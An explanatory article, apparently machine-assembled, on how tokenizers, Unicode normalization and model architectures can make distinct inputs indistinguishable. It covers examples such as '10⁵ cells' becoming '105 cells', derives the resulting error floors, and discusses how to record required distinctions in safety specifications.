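# Inputs a Model Cannot Tell Apart: Finding Them, Measuring the Errors They Force, and Recording Them in Safety Specifications

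## What it means for a model to be unable to tell two inputs apart

A machine-learning system processes an input in stages. Two different inputs form a collision when a stage, or the whole system, maps them to exactly the same result. Many collisions are harmless, and designers intend some of them. For example, a spam filter loses little by treating "FREE" and "free" as one word. A collision does damage when the task requires the system to treat the two inputs differently, because the system then handles at least one of them wrongly.

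Text normalization, which rewrites characters into a standard form before a language model reads them, can make two different inputs identical. A common form called NFKC turns a superscript digit into an ordinary one, as the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) illustrates with a raised 5. A laboratory protocol that calls for "10⁵ cells" therefore reaches the model as "105 cells", the same text as a protocol that really does call for 105 cells. The quantities differ by a factor of about 950. The surrounding text may indicate which one the writer meant, but if the protocols are otherwise identical, the model has to treat them the same way. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

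Whether a system has this collision depends on its tokenizer, the program that turns text into the numbered units (tokens) a language model reads. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings of 14 tokenizers. The tokenizer for the multilingual model XGLM applies NFKC, while those for GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 apply no normalization. Developers can introduce the collision without choosing to, because the tokenizer library SentencePiece applies a variant of NFKC by default.

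### Why later stages cannot repair the loss

Let h be everything the system f does up to the point where the two inputs x and x′ coincide, and let g be everything it does afterwards, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). If h(x) = h(x′), then g receives the same value both times, so f(x) = g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) = f(x′).

This argument holds for any g, including a network of any size trained for any length of time. Adding both inputs to the training data with their correct labels does not help, because g receives them as one input with two contradictory labels. Language models usually sample their answers from a probability distribution, and the argument still holds if f(x) stands for that distribution. A run on "10⁵ cells" and a run on "105 cells" may give different answers because of the sampling, just as two runs on "105 cells" may.

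The argument holds only if the later computation depends on the input solely through h(x), a condition that Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Task-Relevant Null-Space Residuals for Non-Injective Neural Mappings*. If a side path carries information around h, the model can still distinguish inputs that h maps to the same value. They tested this on image models that save computation by merging similar patches of a picture into a weighted average. Different patches can produce the same average; for example, (2, 4) and (3, 3) both average to 3. Some existing methods copy the average back to each patch's position afterwards, which restores the number of patches but not the differences between them. Feng and colleagues kept the averaging and carried the discarded differences along a separate trained branch.

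When the models labelled every pixel of an image, the branch raised the overlap score in 34 of 36 configurations, by up to 31.51 points on a 100-point scale. In the other two, both with mild merging, the score fell by at most 0.04 points. The branch adds trainable parameters as well as information, so the gain does not measure only what the averaging had lost. But the gains were generally larger where the merging was heavier, as one would expect if the missing information was the main problem.

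### The path of an input through a system

A language model processes input in stages: raw data → normalization → tokens → context window → layers → output. Each stage can erase a difference between two inputs.

| Stage | What happens | A difference that can vanish there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | A program extracts text from a file | A printed superscript comes out as an ordinary digit |
| Normalization | A program rewrites characters into a standard form | "10⁵" and "105" |
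| Tokens | The tokenizer replaces text with numbered units | Two rare symbols outside the vocabulary both become the unknown token, a single placeholder |
| Context window | The system passes on only as many tokens as the model can read at once | Two contracts differ only in a clause beyond the cut |
| Layers | The network combines the tokens, often by weighted averaging | (2, 4) and (3, 3) have the same average |
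| Output | The system turns scores into a decision | Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 for "approve" both give "approve" |

A difference between two inputs that is lost at one stage of a model is unavailable to all later stages, unless a side path carries it past that stage. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) expresses the same idea with sets. For an input x, the first set contains every input that gives the same result as x after the first layer of a network, the second set contains every input that gives the same result as x after the second layer, and so on to the final decision. Each set contains the one before it, so inputs that become indistinguishable from x at one layer remain so at every later layer, and later layers can add more.

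Someone examining a real system can therefore run the two inputs through it, compare the results after each stage, and note the first stage where they are equal. The repair has to change that stage or pass the missing information around it. For example, if the two protocols are already identical when the text is extracted from a PDF, using a tokenizer without normalization will not restore the superscript.

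Guarantees about later stages do not help here either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved one for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. With probability one over the random starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts), such a model gives different token sequences different internal states at the last position, the state that determines the next token. But an NFKC tokenizer turns "10⁵ cells" and "105 cells" into the same token sequence, so the theorem does not apply to them.

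### Invariance, equivariance and injectivity

Three properties of maps come up often in discussions of collisions. Let T be a change one can make to any input, such as rotating an image or reordering a list.

A map h is invariant under a transformation T if h(Tx) = h(x) for every input x. For example, the word count of a sentence is invariant under reordering of its words. A map is equivariant if h(Tx) = T′h(x) for every x, where T′ is the change to the output that corresponds to T. A program that outlines a tumour in a scan should be equivariant under rotation, so that turning the scan by 90 degrees turns the outline by 90 degrees. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Writing a word backwards is injective, because anyone can recover the original, but converting it to lower case is not, because "Polish" and "polish" both become "polish".

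If a model is invariant under a transformation T that changes some input x, then it has a collision, because x and Tx are different inputs with the same output. Collisions can also occur without a simple transformation connecting the inputs, as when different files share a checksum. Equivariance need not lose any information. If rotating a scan rotates the outline a model produces, the outline still shows which way the scan was turned.

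None of these properties is good or bad apart from a task. Invariance to word order suits a word counter and ruins a translator.

### Four ways for two inputs to coincide

An architectural collision holds for every possible setting of the trained weights, so more training data cannot remove it. For example, a text encoder, a network that turns a caption into a vector, might add up one vector per word. The captions "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" contain the same words, so their sums are equal whatever vectors training assigns to the words. Lo (2026) proves the general version in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*. If a caption's vector depends only on which words occur and how often, a system that matches captions to images by comparing vectors gives any two captions with the same word counts the same score for every image, and does no better than chance at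 choosing between them.

Other collisions are accidental, meaning that different weights would remove them. For example, a very common building block is a unit that computes max(0, wx). It gives 0 for both inputs 1 and 2 if the weight w is negative, but gives different results if w is positive. With random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, one unit merges the two inputs half the time. A layer of ten independent units merges them only if all ten weights are negative, which happens about once in a thousand draws.

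The division between architectural and accidental collisions is much sharper for networks built entirely from real-analytic functions, a class of smooth functions. Nikolaou and colleagues consider the squared distance between the internal states that two prompts produce. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. A given pair therefore collides for all weights or for practically none. A single setting of the weights that separates the pair shows that the collision is not architectural, and in exact arithmetic an untrained copy with random weights would almost surely provide such a setting if one exists. Nikolaou and colleagues prove their theorem by constructing a separating setting for any two different token sequences.

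Collisions in such models therefore have to be constructed deliberately. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of assigning two vocabulary items the same embedding, the vector that represents a token at the model's first layer. Any two prompts that differ only by swapping those items then produce identical states. Ordinary training might come close to this. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that rarely appear in training, notes that the input embeddings of such tokens tend to zero under weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights. Two embeddings that shrink towards zero also approach each other. A model may therefore confuse such tokens, an inference that is easy to check on a model with open weights.

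A learned invariance comes from training, not from the design. The CLIP family of image-and-caption models has trouble with the captions about the car and the dog, but for a different reason than the word-adding encoder. CLIP's text encoder can represent word order. Lo measured the text encoders of 18 deployed models and found that captions with swapped colours get different vectors, but the distance between them was only about 25 to 35 per cent of what the geometry allowed, given how close each model keeps captions made of the same words.

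Lo attributes this weakness largely to the training objective, which rewards a model very little for separating such captions when training rarely contrasts them. NegCLIP, the model closest to its limit, had been trained with swapped captions as explicit wrong answers, but such training could not have helped the word-adding encoder.

In a near-collision, the internal representations of two inputs differ by so little that rounding or noise may erase the difference. For example, 0.12341 and 0.12344 become equal when rounded to three decimal places. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that, if positional information fades with distance, the final representations of a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated get ever closer as the length grows. In Google's Gemma 7B, the gap was near the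 limit of machine precision at around 50 repeated digits. This is compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues because that theorem concerns exact real numbers. The composition argument applies from the point where rounding makes two representations equal.

### How collisions differ from adversarial examples and from unused information

An adversarial example is usually an input that someone has altered slightly, say by adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat, so that a classifier's answer changes although the right answer has not. In a harmful collision, by contrast, the model fails to react to a change that should affect its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues call inputs altered in this way invariance-based adversarial examples, and they replaced the visible content of images without changing any of a classifier's 1,000 class scores.

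The same mistake can make a model look too sensitive or too insensitive. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a cat "dog". The model looks too sensitive when we compare that picture with a similar cat picture it labels correctly, and too insensitive when we compare it with a dog picture that gets the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that only the reference image has changed. The choice of reference matters for testing. The usual robustness test makes small changes that preserve the right answer and checks that the output stays the same. A classifier that answered "dog" to everything would pass this test, so finding collisions requires pairs of inputs whose right answers differ.

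A model can also hold the information it needs and use it badly. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image network whose layers are fully invertible, so that no difference between two images disappears before the final step. That step uses only as many of the network's final numbers as there are classes and ignores the rest. In a toy task with points on two spheres of different radius, they trained a second classifier on the ignored numbers, and it correctly classified altered points that the original classifier got wrong. To address the problem, they kept the same layers and changed the training loss to push class information into the numbers that the final step uses.

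Finding out which of these problems a system has requires looking at its intermediate stages as well as its outputs. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example in which two models make identical predictions on every input, but one discards a variable from its internal representation and the other keeps it. If a second classifier trained on a stage's results can separate the two inputs, the difference between them is still present at that stage. If it cannot, the difference may be gone, or the classifier may be too weak to find it. A collision is certain only when the stage's results for the two inputs are exactly equal.

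Changing the prompt can sometimes show whether the input still contains the information a model needs. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, and at about 300 digits it began to answer "one". Adding a hint to check carefully improved the results considerably, so the tokens still contained the zero. Adding the same hint to both laboratory protocols would not help, because they would still be identical after normalization. Telling them apart would require changing the normalizer or sending the original characters around it.

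## Deciding which collisions matter and how much error they force

Any real system has far more collisions than anyone could list, and most of them do no harm. To find the harmful ones, it helps to start with the task and list the required distinctions, which are the pairs or classes of inputs that the system must treat differently, before checking whether the system can make them.

### Deriving required distinctions from harms

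Suppose a laboratory uses a language model to turn written protocols into instructions for a pipetting robot. One harm to avoid is the robot ruining an experiment by dispensing the wrong number of cells. This would happen if the instructions gave the wrong quantity, and the right quantity depends partly on whether a digit in the protocol is an exponent. Two protocols that are identical except that one has "10⁵ cells" and the other "105 cells" are therefore a pair to check. The last step is to list the acceptable outputs for each. No instruction to the robot is acceptable for both, so the model must distinguish them. If the laboratory used the model only to file protocols by topic, "cell culture" would be correct for both and the collision would be harmless.

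This pair is one example of protocols that differ only in whether a digit is raised, and a safety specification can record all such pairs as one entry.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) organized chatbot requests in a grid of seven kinds of harm, such as fraud or the misuse of private data, and six kinds of help, such as explanation, planning or troubleshooting. The existing collection of unsafe prompts they started from covered some combinations thinly, so they generated more to fill the gaps. For each of 115 tasks, they then produced a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious request that match in topic, detail and complexity and differ only in the intent they express. If the malicious requests were also more technical, a model could pass the test by reacting to jargon rather than to intent.

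These requests differ in wording, so a model can in principle separate them. But a malicious person can also send the benign wording, and the model then receives the same text from two people with different purposes. A list of required distinctions should include such cases, because no change to the model alone can fix them.

### Collisions worth having

Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES string, which lists its atoms in the order of a walk through the molecule. The walk can start at different atoms, so one molecule has many strings. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which presents a family of chemistry models called MIST, gives the example of C=CCC and CCC=C. These strings stand for the same molecule, so a model should make the same prediction for both. The MIST architecture does not enforce this, but the paper reports that training on randomly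 reordered strings made the predictions more consistent without harming performance.

Models that lack this collision lose accuracy. In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) asked 38 open-weight language models questions such as how many rings a molecule contains. The ten best models all did worse when the same molecules were written as less standard strings. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini-high matched the atoms in two strings for the same molecule. It scored 69 per cent when the strings followed standard rules after a random starting atom, and 52 per cent when the order was fully random.

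Language models have a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, because their answers can change with the order of the options. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B on a set of science questions. It averaged 55.2 per cent accuracy over all orders, but answered only 23.7 per cent of the questions correctly in every order. Picking one option at random for each question and keeping it in every order would give 25 per cent. Egressy and Stühmer then changed the model so that the position numbers in each option start from the same value and the tokens of one option cannot attend to those of another. With these changes, reordering the options provably leaves the output unchanged, and accuracy was 57.8 per cent in every order. Running an ordinary model on every order and taking a majority vote also gives consistent answers, but takes 24 runs for four options.

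Such a design can also erase differences that matter. An intermediate version of the model used the shared position numbers but let the options attend to one another, so it could not distinguish someone who finds Paris great and London awful from someone who finds Paris awful and London great. Both inputs put the same words at the same positions. The guarantee for the final version assumes exact arithmetic, but Egressy and Stühmer saw no inconsistencies when they evaluated that version at 32-bit precision.

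Built-in symmetry can also reduce the amount of data a model needs, because the model does not have to learn the symmetry from examples. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built a version of a standard image network that is equivariant under quarter-turns. Trained from scratch on each of nine datasets, it beat the original by 10.26 percentage points on average, with about a sixth of the parameters. The advantage shrank by almost 10 points for every tenfold increase in training images. When both networks were first trained on the large ImageNet collection, the original scored 2.84 points higher.

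Hölzl and colleagues also compared a version of their network that passed orientation information to the final classifier with one that discarded it, so that an image and its quarter-turn collided. The version that kept the information scored 4.97 points higher on average. The version with the collision still beat the ordinary network on eight of the nine datasets, but lost about 8 points on a set of scene photographs, where knowing which way is up may well help. A designer can therefore get the data savings of symmetry without accepting the collision.

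For molecules, the advantage of built-in symmetry can grow with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million examples. When data was the limiting factor, the error fell in proportion to D^(−β), where D is the amount of data. The exponent β was 0.31 for a network with no built-in rotational symmetry and 0.75 for the network with the richest symmetric representation. Ten times as much data therefore halves the first network's error and cuts the second's to less than a fifth. Training the first network with an added penalty for asymmetric predictions did not bring the same benefit.

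Other results are less favourable. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) also found that a symmetric model for molecules improved faster as data was added, but with little data, an ordinary model trained on randomly rotated examples was sometimes more accurate. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites several reports that exactly symmetric models need careful tuning and are hard to train at scale. The data savings depend on the task, so a developer has to measure them. Consistent answers are the more dependable benefit, because a built-in invariance guarantees them for all inputs, while training can make a model consistent on the inputs someone has tested.

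### When limited capacity breaks a symmetry

Chlon and Chlon (2026) proved in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* that a model with limited capacity can fail to become invariant even with unlimited symmetric training data and perfect training.

Their simplest example is a model that must compute the similarity of two directions in space, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. Rotating both directions together leaves this sum unchanged. A model that can compute only two products is most accurate with x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, or a rotated version of it. This shorter sum ignores one axis, so the model's answer can change when the pair rotates. A rotation-invariant model with two products can only give the same answer for every pair, which is less accurate.

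More generally, a symmetry sorts the directions a model can use into blocks, and an invariant model must use all of a block or none of it. In one of Chlon and Chlon's examples, the first block has one direction, which contributes 1 to the captured signal. The second has three directions that contribute 0.64 each, and the third has five that contribute 0.36 each. With room for six directions, an unrestricted model uses the six strongest and captures 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 = 3.64. The best invariant model uses only the first two blocks and captures 2.92, because the third block doesn't fit in the remaining space. For a problem with Gaussian noise of variance σ², Chlon and Chlon prove that the invariant model's extra log loss (a standard penalty for poor predictions) is exactly the difference in captured signal, 0.72, divided by 2σ², or 0.36/σ².

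The same limit applies to an attention head, the part of a language model that compares tokens, because it uses a fixed number of products to compare two tokens. Chlon and Chlon trained small heads to reproduce a rotation-invariant similarity. With squared-error training, the heads were invariant only at sizes 1, 4, 9 and 16, where whole blocks fit. With softmax attention concentrated on relatively few tokens, heads that broke the symmetry beat every invariant head built from whole blocks at 16 of the 20 sizes tested.

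These are small synthetic experiments. For directions in three-dimensional space, heads of the usual size, 64 or 128, have room for all the blocks that are likely to matter, although blocks grow quickly in higher dimensions. Still, the result means that more data will not always stop a model from treating equivalent inputs differently. A developer who needs consistent answers can instead increase capacity or supply inputs that are already invariant, such as distances between atoms.

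### The error floor

Now suppose that two inputs x and x′ collide although the task requires the system to distinguish them. Let A be the set of acceptable outputs for x and A′ the set for x′, with no output in both. Because the inputs collide, the system draws its output from the same probability distribution in both cases. Let q be the probability that the output falls in A, and q′ the probability that it falls in A′. No output can fall in both sets, so q + q′ ≤ 1. The system fails on x with probability 1 − q and on x′ with probability 1 − q′, and therefore

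(1 − q) + (1 − q′) = 2 − (q + q′) ≥ 1.

A deterministic system always fails on at least one of the two inputs. A system that samples its outputs can spread the failures, for example by failing half the time on each, but its two failure probabilities still add up to at least 1. If someone runs each input once, this system can get both right by luck with probability q × q′, where q and q′ are its chances of being right on each input. That probability is at most 1/4, but a single test in which both outputs are right does not disprove a collision.

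*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies this kind of bound to trigram models, older language models that predict each word from the previous two. If two equally common prompts end in the same two words but need different continuations, a trigram model must have an error rate of at least 1/2.

The bound extends to groups of any size. Suppose that each input has one correct answer, and sort all inputs into groups that collide with one another. Within a group the system can do no better than to give the most common correct answer every time, and it is then wrong on all the other inputs in the group. The smallest possible error rate, the error floor, is therefore

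error floor = Σ over groups G of [P(G) − max over y of P(G, y)],

where P(G) is the probability that an input falls in group G, and P(G, y) is the probability that it falls in G and has the correct answer y. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved this for models with built-in invariance and showed that a sufficiently flexible model can reach the floor. An earlier version in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) applied only when the inputs in a group were equally common. For example, if two colliding inputs have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different correct answers, they contribute 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to the floor. A group whose members share a correct answer contributes nothing.

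Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits with a network that ignores quarter-turns and mirror images. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the network can get at most half of the 6s and 9s right. If all ten digits are equally common, these two make up 20 per cent of the images, and the lowest possible error rate is 10 per cent. The measured error was only 7.5 per cent. They suggest that in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6, so not all the pairs collided. An error rate reliably below a calculated floor is a sign that an assumption behind the calculation is wrong.

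If the output is a number and the penalty is the squared error, the best single answer for a group is the average of the correct values, and the floor on the average penalty is their variance. For two equally common inputs with correct values 10 and 30, the best answer is 20, which is wrong for both inputs and gives a squared error of 100 on each.

Equivariance can also force errors, even when no two inputs collide. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot controller that had to mirror its action whenever the scene was mirrored. This constraint suits stacking blocks, but not sorting them by the rule "red cube to the left, yellow triangle to the right". If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking and the rest are sorting, the highest possible success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to it.

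### When some mistakes cost more than others

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, which is rarely right for safety. Suppose 10,000 people send a chatbot the same question about opening a certain lock without its key. 9,900 of them are locked out of their homes, and 100 are burglars. Suppose also that a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and helping a burglar does 1,000.

| Policy | Requests handled wrongly | Total cost |
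|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 100 | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 9,900 | 9,900 × 1 = 9,900 |

Answering everyone reaches the error floor of 1 per cent, but its expected cost is about ten times that of refusing everyone, which is wrong 99 per cent of the time. Refusing a random share p of the requests does no better than refusing everyone, because the expected cost is 100,000 − 90,100p, which is lowest when p = 1. In general, choosing the output with the lowest expected cost for each group of colliding inputs, and adding up these costs, gives the smallest possible total.

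The best policy depends on how common dangerous requests are. At this ratio of losses, refusing everyone gives a lower total loss if more than 1 in 1,001 requests is dangerous. With 9 burglars among the 10,000, the total loss would be 9,000 from answering everyone and 9,991 from refusing everyone. So an operator who cannot estimate the share of dangerous requests to within a factor of ten may not know which policy is better.

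The calculation also gives the value of repairing the collision. A system that could tell the two kinds of customer apart perfectly would incur no loss, so in the original example a perfect repair is worth up to 9,900 units per 10,000 requests.

### What is guaranteed, and when the guarantee fails

If two colliding inputs have no acceptable output in common, a deterministic system must mishandle at least one of them. A system with random outputs must mishandle at least one of them at least half the time. Either input could be the one mishandled, but a model trained only for accuracy will tend to give the answer that suits the more common input, so it will tend to treat dangerous requests as harmless when they are rare. These are minimum errors, and a system can make many other mistakes on the same inputs.

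The guarantee does not apply if some output is acceptable for both inputs. A refusal may be such an output if the specification allows needless refusals, but it still denies help to people with legitimate requests, as in the lock example. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training meant to produce better shared answers. It rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity, so it targets the safety of the answer, whatever the user's intent. A chatbot trained this way might tell everyone who asks the lock question how to find a licensed locksmith.

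Someone still has to check that the shared answer is acceptable for both inputs. Uppaal and colleagues found that when models answered ambiguous requests in general terms, without giving procedures, the answers were often unsafe. When models first turned the request into a safer task, their answers were unsafe much less often.

An extra input channel also removes the guarantee of error if it provides information that distinguishes the colliding cases. For example, a verified record that the customer lives at the address would separate most locked-out residents from burglars, but a text box where anyone can type "I live here" would not.

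The system may also be able to gather information before it acts. Asking "Do you mean one hundred and five cells, or one hundred thousand?" is an acceptable first response to both laboratory protocols, and the user's reply can then distinguish them. But the reply goes through the same processing, so if the user answers "10⁵", the model receives "105" again.

Finally, a pair contributes nothing to the floor if one of its members never occurs in use. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) found that the floors on standard graph datasets are often close to zero. Even then, a built-in symmetry can make the task harder to learn. In another test by Wang and colleagues, different shades of grey marked the left and right sides of the robot's workspace, so the mirror image of a scene never occurred. The controller with built-in mirror symmetry had to learn to use the shades to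 tell left from right, and it succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Past use is a poor guide where someone could gain from a collision, because an attacker who knows of a colliding pair can send the input that had never occurred.

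## Checking the tokenizer

The tokenizer is the easiest stage of a language model to check for collisions. It is an ordinary program that runs without the model, and in normal use it always returns the same list of token numbers for the same text. A developer can therefore compare the lists for millions of texts, and for some tokenizers can prove that no two different texts produce the same list.

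### Operations that lose information

Many collisions come from steps that clean up the text before the tokenizer splits it. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) points out that these steps can make a tokenizer non-injective even if its abstract description looks injective. The table gives one colliding pair for each common operation.

| Operation | Two inputs that collide | What the model receives | Where it happens |
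|---|---|---|---|
| NFC normalization | "é" as one character; "e" followed by a separate accent | "é" as one character | Qwen-3, Aya |
| NFD normalization | The same pair | "e" followed by a separate accent | TokenMonster |
| NFKC normalization | "1½ tablets"; "11⁄2 tablets" | "11⁄2 tablets" | XGLM |
| Lower-casing | "5 mW" (milliwatts); "5 MW" (megawatts) | "5 mw" | BERT, uncased version |
| Accent stripping | "Un policier tué" (a police officer killed); "Un policier tue" (a police officer kills) | "un policier tue" | BERT, uncased version |
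| Merging of whitespace | Two Python programs that differ only in indentation | One line with single spaces | Multilingual BERT, XGLM |
| Unknown token | "{"; "}" | The unknown token | T5 |
| Replacement of invalid bytes | "£500"; "€500", both from an old Windows file | "�500" | Programs that read the file as UTF-8 |

BERT and T5 are older Google language models. The entries for the other tokenizers follow the settings that Altıntaş and colleagues list.

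The two versions of "é" look the same on screen, and most tasks should treat them alike. But a Linux folder can contain two files whose names differ only in which version they use. If a user asks an agent built on Qwen-3 to delete one of them, both names reach the model as the same tokens. Switching from NFC to NFD would not help, because the two forms merge the same texts and differ only in which version they keep.

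NFKC merges many more inputs. It converts "½" to "1⁄2" without adding a space in front, so "1½ tablets" becomes "11⁄2 tablets", which reads as eleven halves. This merging can also be useful. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on simple questions written in styled Unicode characters, such as letters in circles. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent on average relative to plain text, but by only 11 per cent for the model with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts styled characters to ordinary ones. However, this tokenizer cannot faithfully represent text where the styling matters.

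Lower-casing is most harmful in notations where case affects meaning. In SMILES, the notation for molecules, a lower-case "c" is a carbon atom in an aromatic ring. Lower-casing therefore turns C1CCCCC1 (the solvent cyclohexane) into c1ccccc1 (benzene, a known carcinogen).

Whitespace carries meaning in some programming languages. The program on the left deletes files only if the user has confirmed, while the one on the right always deletes them:

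```
if confirmed:              if confirmed:
    log()                      log()
    delete_files()         delete_files()
```

A tokenizer that merges every run of spaces and line breaks into one space produces "if confirmed: log() delete_files()" whether or not the line delete_files() was indented under the "if". The SentencePiece library by default also trims spaces at the beginning and end of a text, so an indented line on its own produces the same tokens as that line without indentation.

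Unknown tokens can make different words indistinguishable. *Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (Zouhar, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tokenizer whose vocabulary contains "two" but neither "cows" nor "birds", so "two cows" and "two birds" become the same sequence. In BERT, a single character outside the vocabulary turns the whole word into the unknown token. Two patients whose surnames each contain such a character would then have the same surname in the model's input. TokenMonster ignores unknown characters, according to Altıntaş and colleagues, so adding one to a text does not change its tokens. Putting every character from the training data into the vocabulary reduces the problem, but as Gastaldi and colleagues note, users can always type a character that the training data did not contain.

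Invalid bytes usually arise when a program reads a file in the wrong encoding. Old Windows files store the pound and euro signs as single bytes that are not valid on their own in UTF-8, the usual encoding today. Many programs replace any such byte with "�", so the two signs become identical before the tokenizer runs. Some tokenizers make similar replacements. OpenAI's tiktoken library does so when a text contains half of a two-part character code, which can happen when another program cuts an emoji in two. The tokenizer in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) prints "�" when it decodes generated tokens that do not form valid text, so two different token sequences can look the same to whoever reads the output.

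### Why byte-level tokenizers keep texts apart

A byte can take 256 values. A byte-level tokenizer has a token for each of them and adds longer tokens for frequent sequences. As *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) explains, such a tokenizer only groups bytes, so joining the tokens in order gives back the original text. Let T be the tokenizer and D the decoder that joins the tokens, so that D(T(x)) = x for every text x. If T(x) = T(x′), then

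x = D(T(x)) = D(T(x′)) = x′.

So no two different texts can collide, whatever tokens the tokenizer has learned. Gastaldi and colleagues call a tokenizer with this property exact.

The proof requires that every byte has a token, that different tokens have different numbers, and that no earlier step changes the text. It also assumes that ordinary text cannot produce the reserved control tokens that mark who is speaking. Altıntaş and colleagues list the tokenizers of GPT-2, Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o as able to fall back on bytes and as applying no Unicode normalization. According to *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, a developer can repair a tokenizer like BERT's by converting it to bytes and adding any missing bytes to the vocabulary, although the model would then have to learn what the new tokens mean.

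Some tokenizers have a setting that adds a space to the start of a text so that its first word looks like a word in mid-sentence. This can break the proof. If the tokenizer adds the space only when the text does not already start with one, "cat" and " cat" become identical. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* therefore guarantees exact recovery only for texts that this step does not change. Its tokenizer recovered all 206,448 sentences in a test covering 204 languages.

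### One text with many token sequences

The decoder of a byte-level tokenizer is usually not injective, because many token sequences can spell the same text. A five-letter word can be split in 2⁴ = 16 ways. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2's vocabulary allows 14 of these for "hello". The tokenizer normally produces only one, so the model is trained almost entirely on that one.

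The risk here is that the model answers the same text differently when it is split into different tokens, for instance because a developer has changed the tokenizer after training. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) measured this on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows how much the scores fell relative to the usual tokenization.

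| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Training can reduce this problem, though not a collision, because each of these token sequences still contains the full text. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on varied tokenizations of English text made the models more robust in other languages too.

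### What unknown tokens cost in chemistry

The most detailed study of information lost in tokenizers is *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* (Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan, 2024), which examined 34 tokenizers, some for chemistry and some for general text.

In SMILES, the common atoms of organic chemistry are written as bare letters. Square brackets enclose other elements, such as [Au] for gold, and any atom with a charge, a specified isotope or a marked spatial arrangement. Most chemistry models treat a whole bracket as one token. A bracket can hold about 28 trillion combinations of these features, too many for any vocabulary to list. The tokenizer replaces any bracket missing from its vocabulary with the unknown token.

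To measure coverage, Wadell and colleagues started from the 126 simplest strings, one for each of the 118 elements and eight for aromatic atoms, then added isotopes, charges and spatial marks. Of the existing chemistry models, only ChemBERTa and TransPolymer had tokenizers that covered everything. SELFormer and ReactionT5 build their tokens from smaller pieces, which should let them represent any atom, but both vocabularies lack the letter "u", so they cannot represent copper (Cu), ruthenium (Ru), gold (Au), europium (Eu), lutetium (Lu), uranium (U) or plutonium (Pu).

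The unknown token was most frequent in two schemes, SPE and APE, which merge common groups of atoms into single tokens. It made up 18.9 per cent of their output on MoleculeNet, a standard benchmark of mainly small organic molecules, and about half on tmQM, a collection of 108,000 metal complexes. Yet both schemes did extremely well on the usual measures of tokenizer quality, which give higher scores for short sequences and an even use of the vocabulary. A developer who relied on those measures would have missed the problem. The general text tokenizers, such as those of GPT-4o and Llama, did not have this problem.

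An unknown token loses little information if the surrounding text shows what it replaced. Wadell and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical model, which predicts a character from the four on either side, to calculate how much information about the hidden characters cannot be recovered from their neighbours. IBM's MoLFormer lost 0.1 nats per molecule on MoleculeNet and 40.3 on tmQM. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the second figure is about 58 bits, or the answers to 58 yes-or-no questions. A model that uses the whole molecule might recover somewhat more than this simple model does.

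Cisplatin is an effective chemotherapy drug, but the molecule with the same atoms arranged differently around the platinum is not. SMILES records this arrangement inside the platinum atom's bracket. If a tokenizer's vocabulary contains neither version of that bracket, the two otherwise identical strings become the same token sequence, and the model has to predict the same effect for both molecules.

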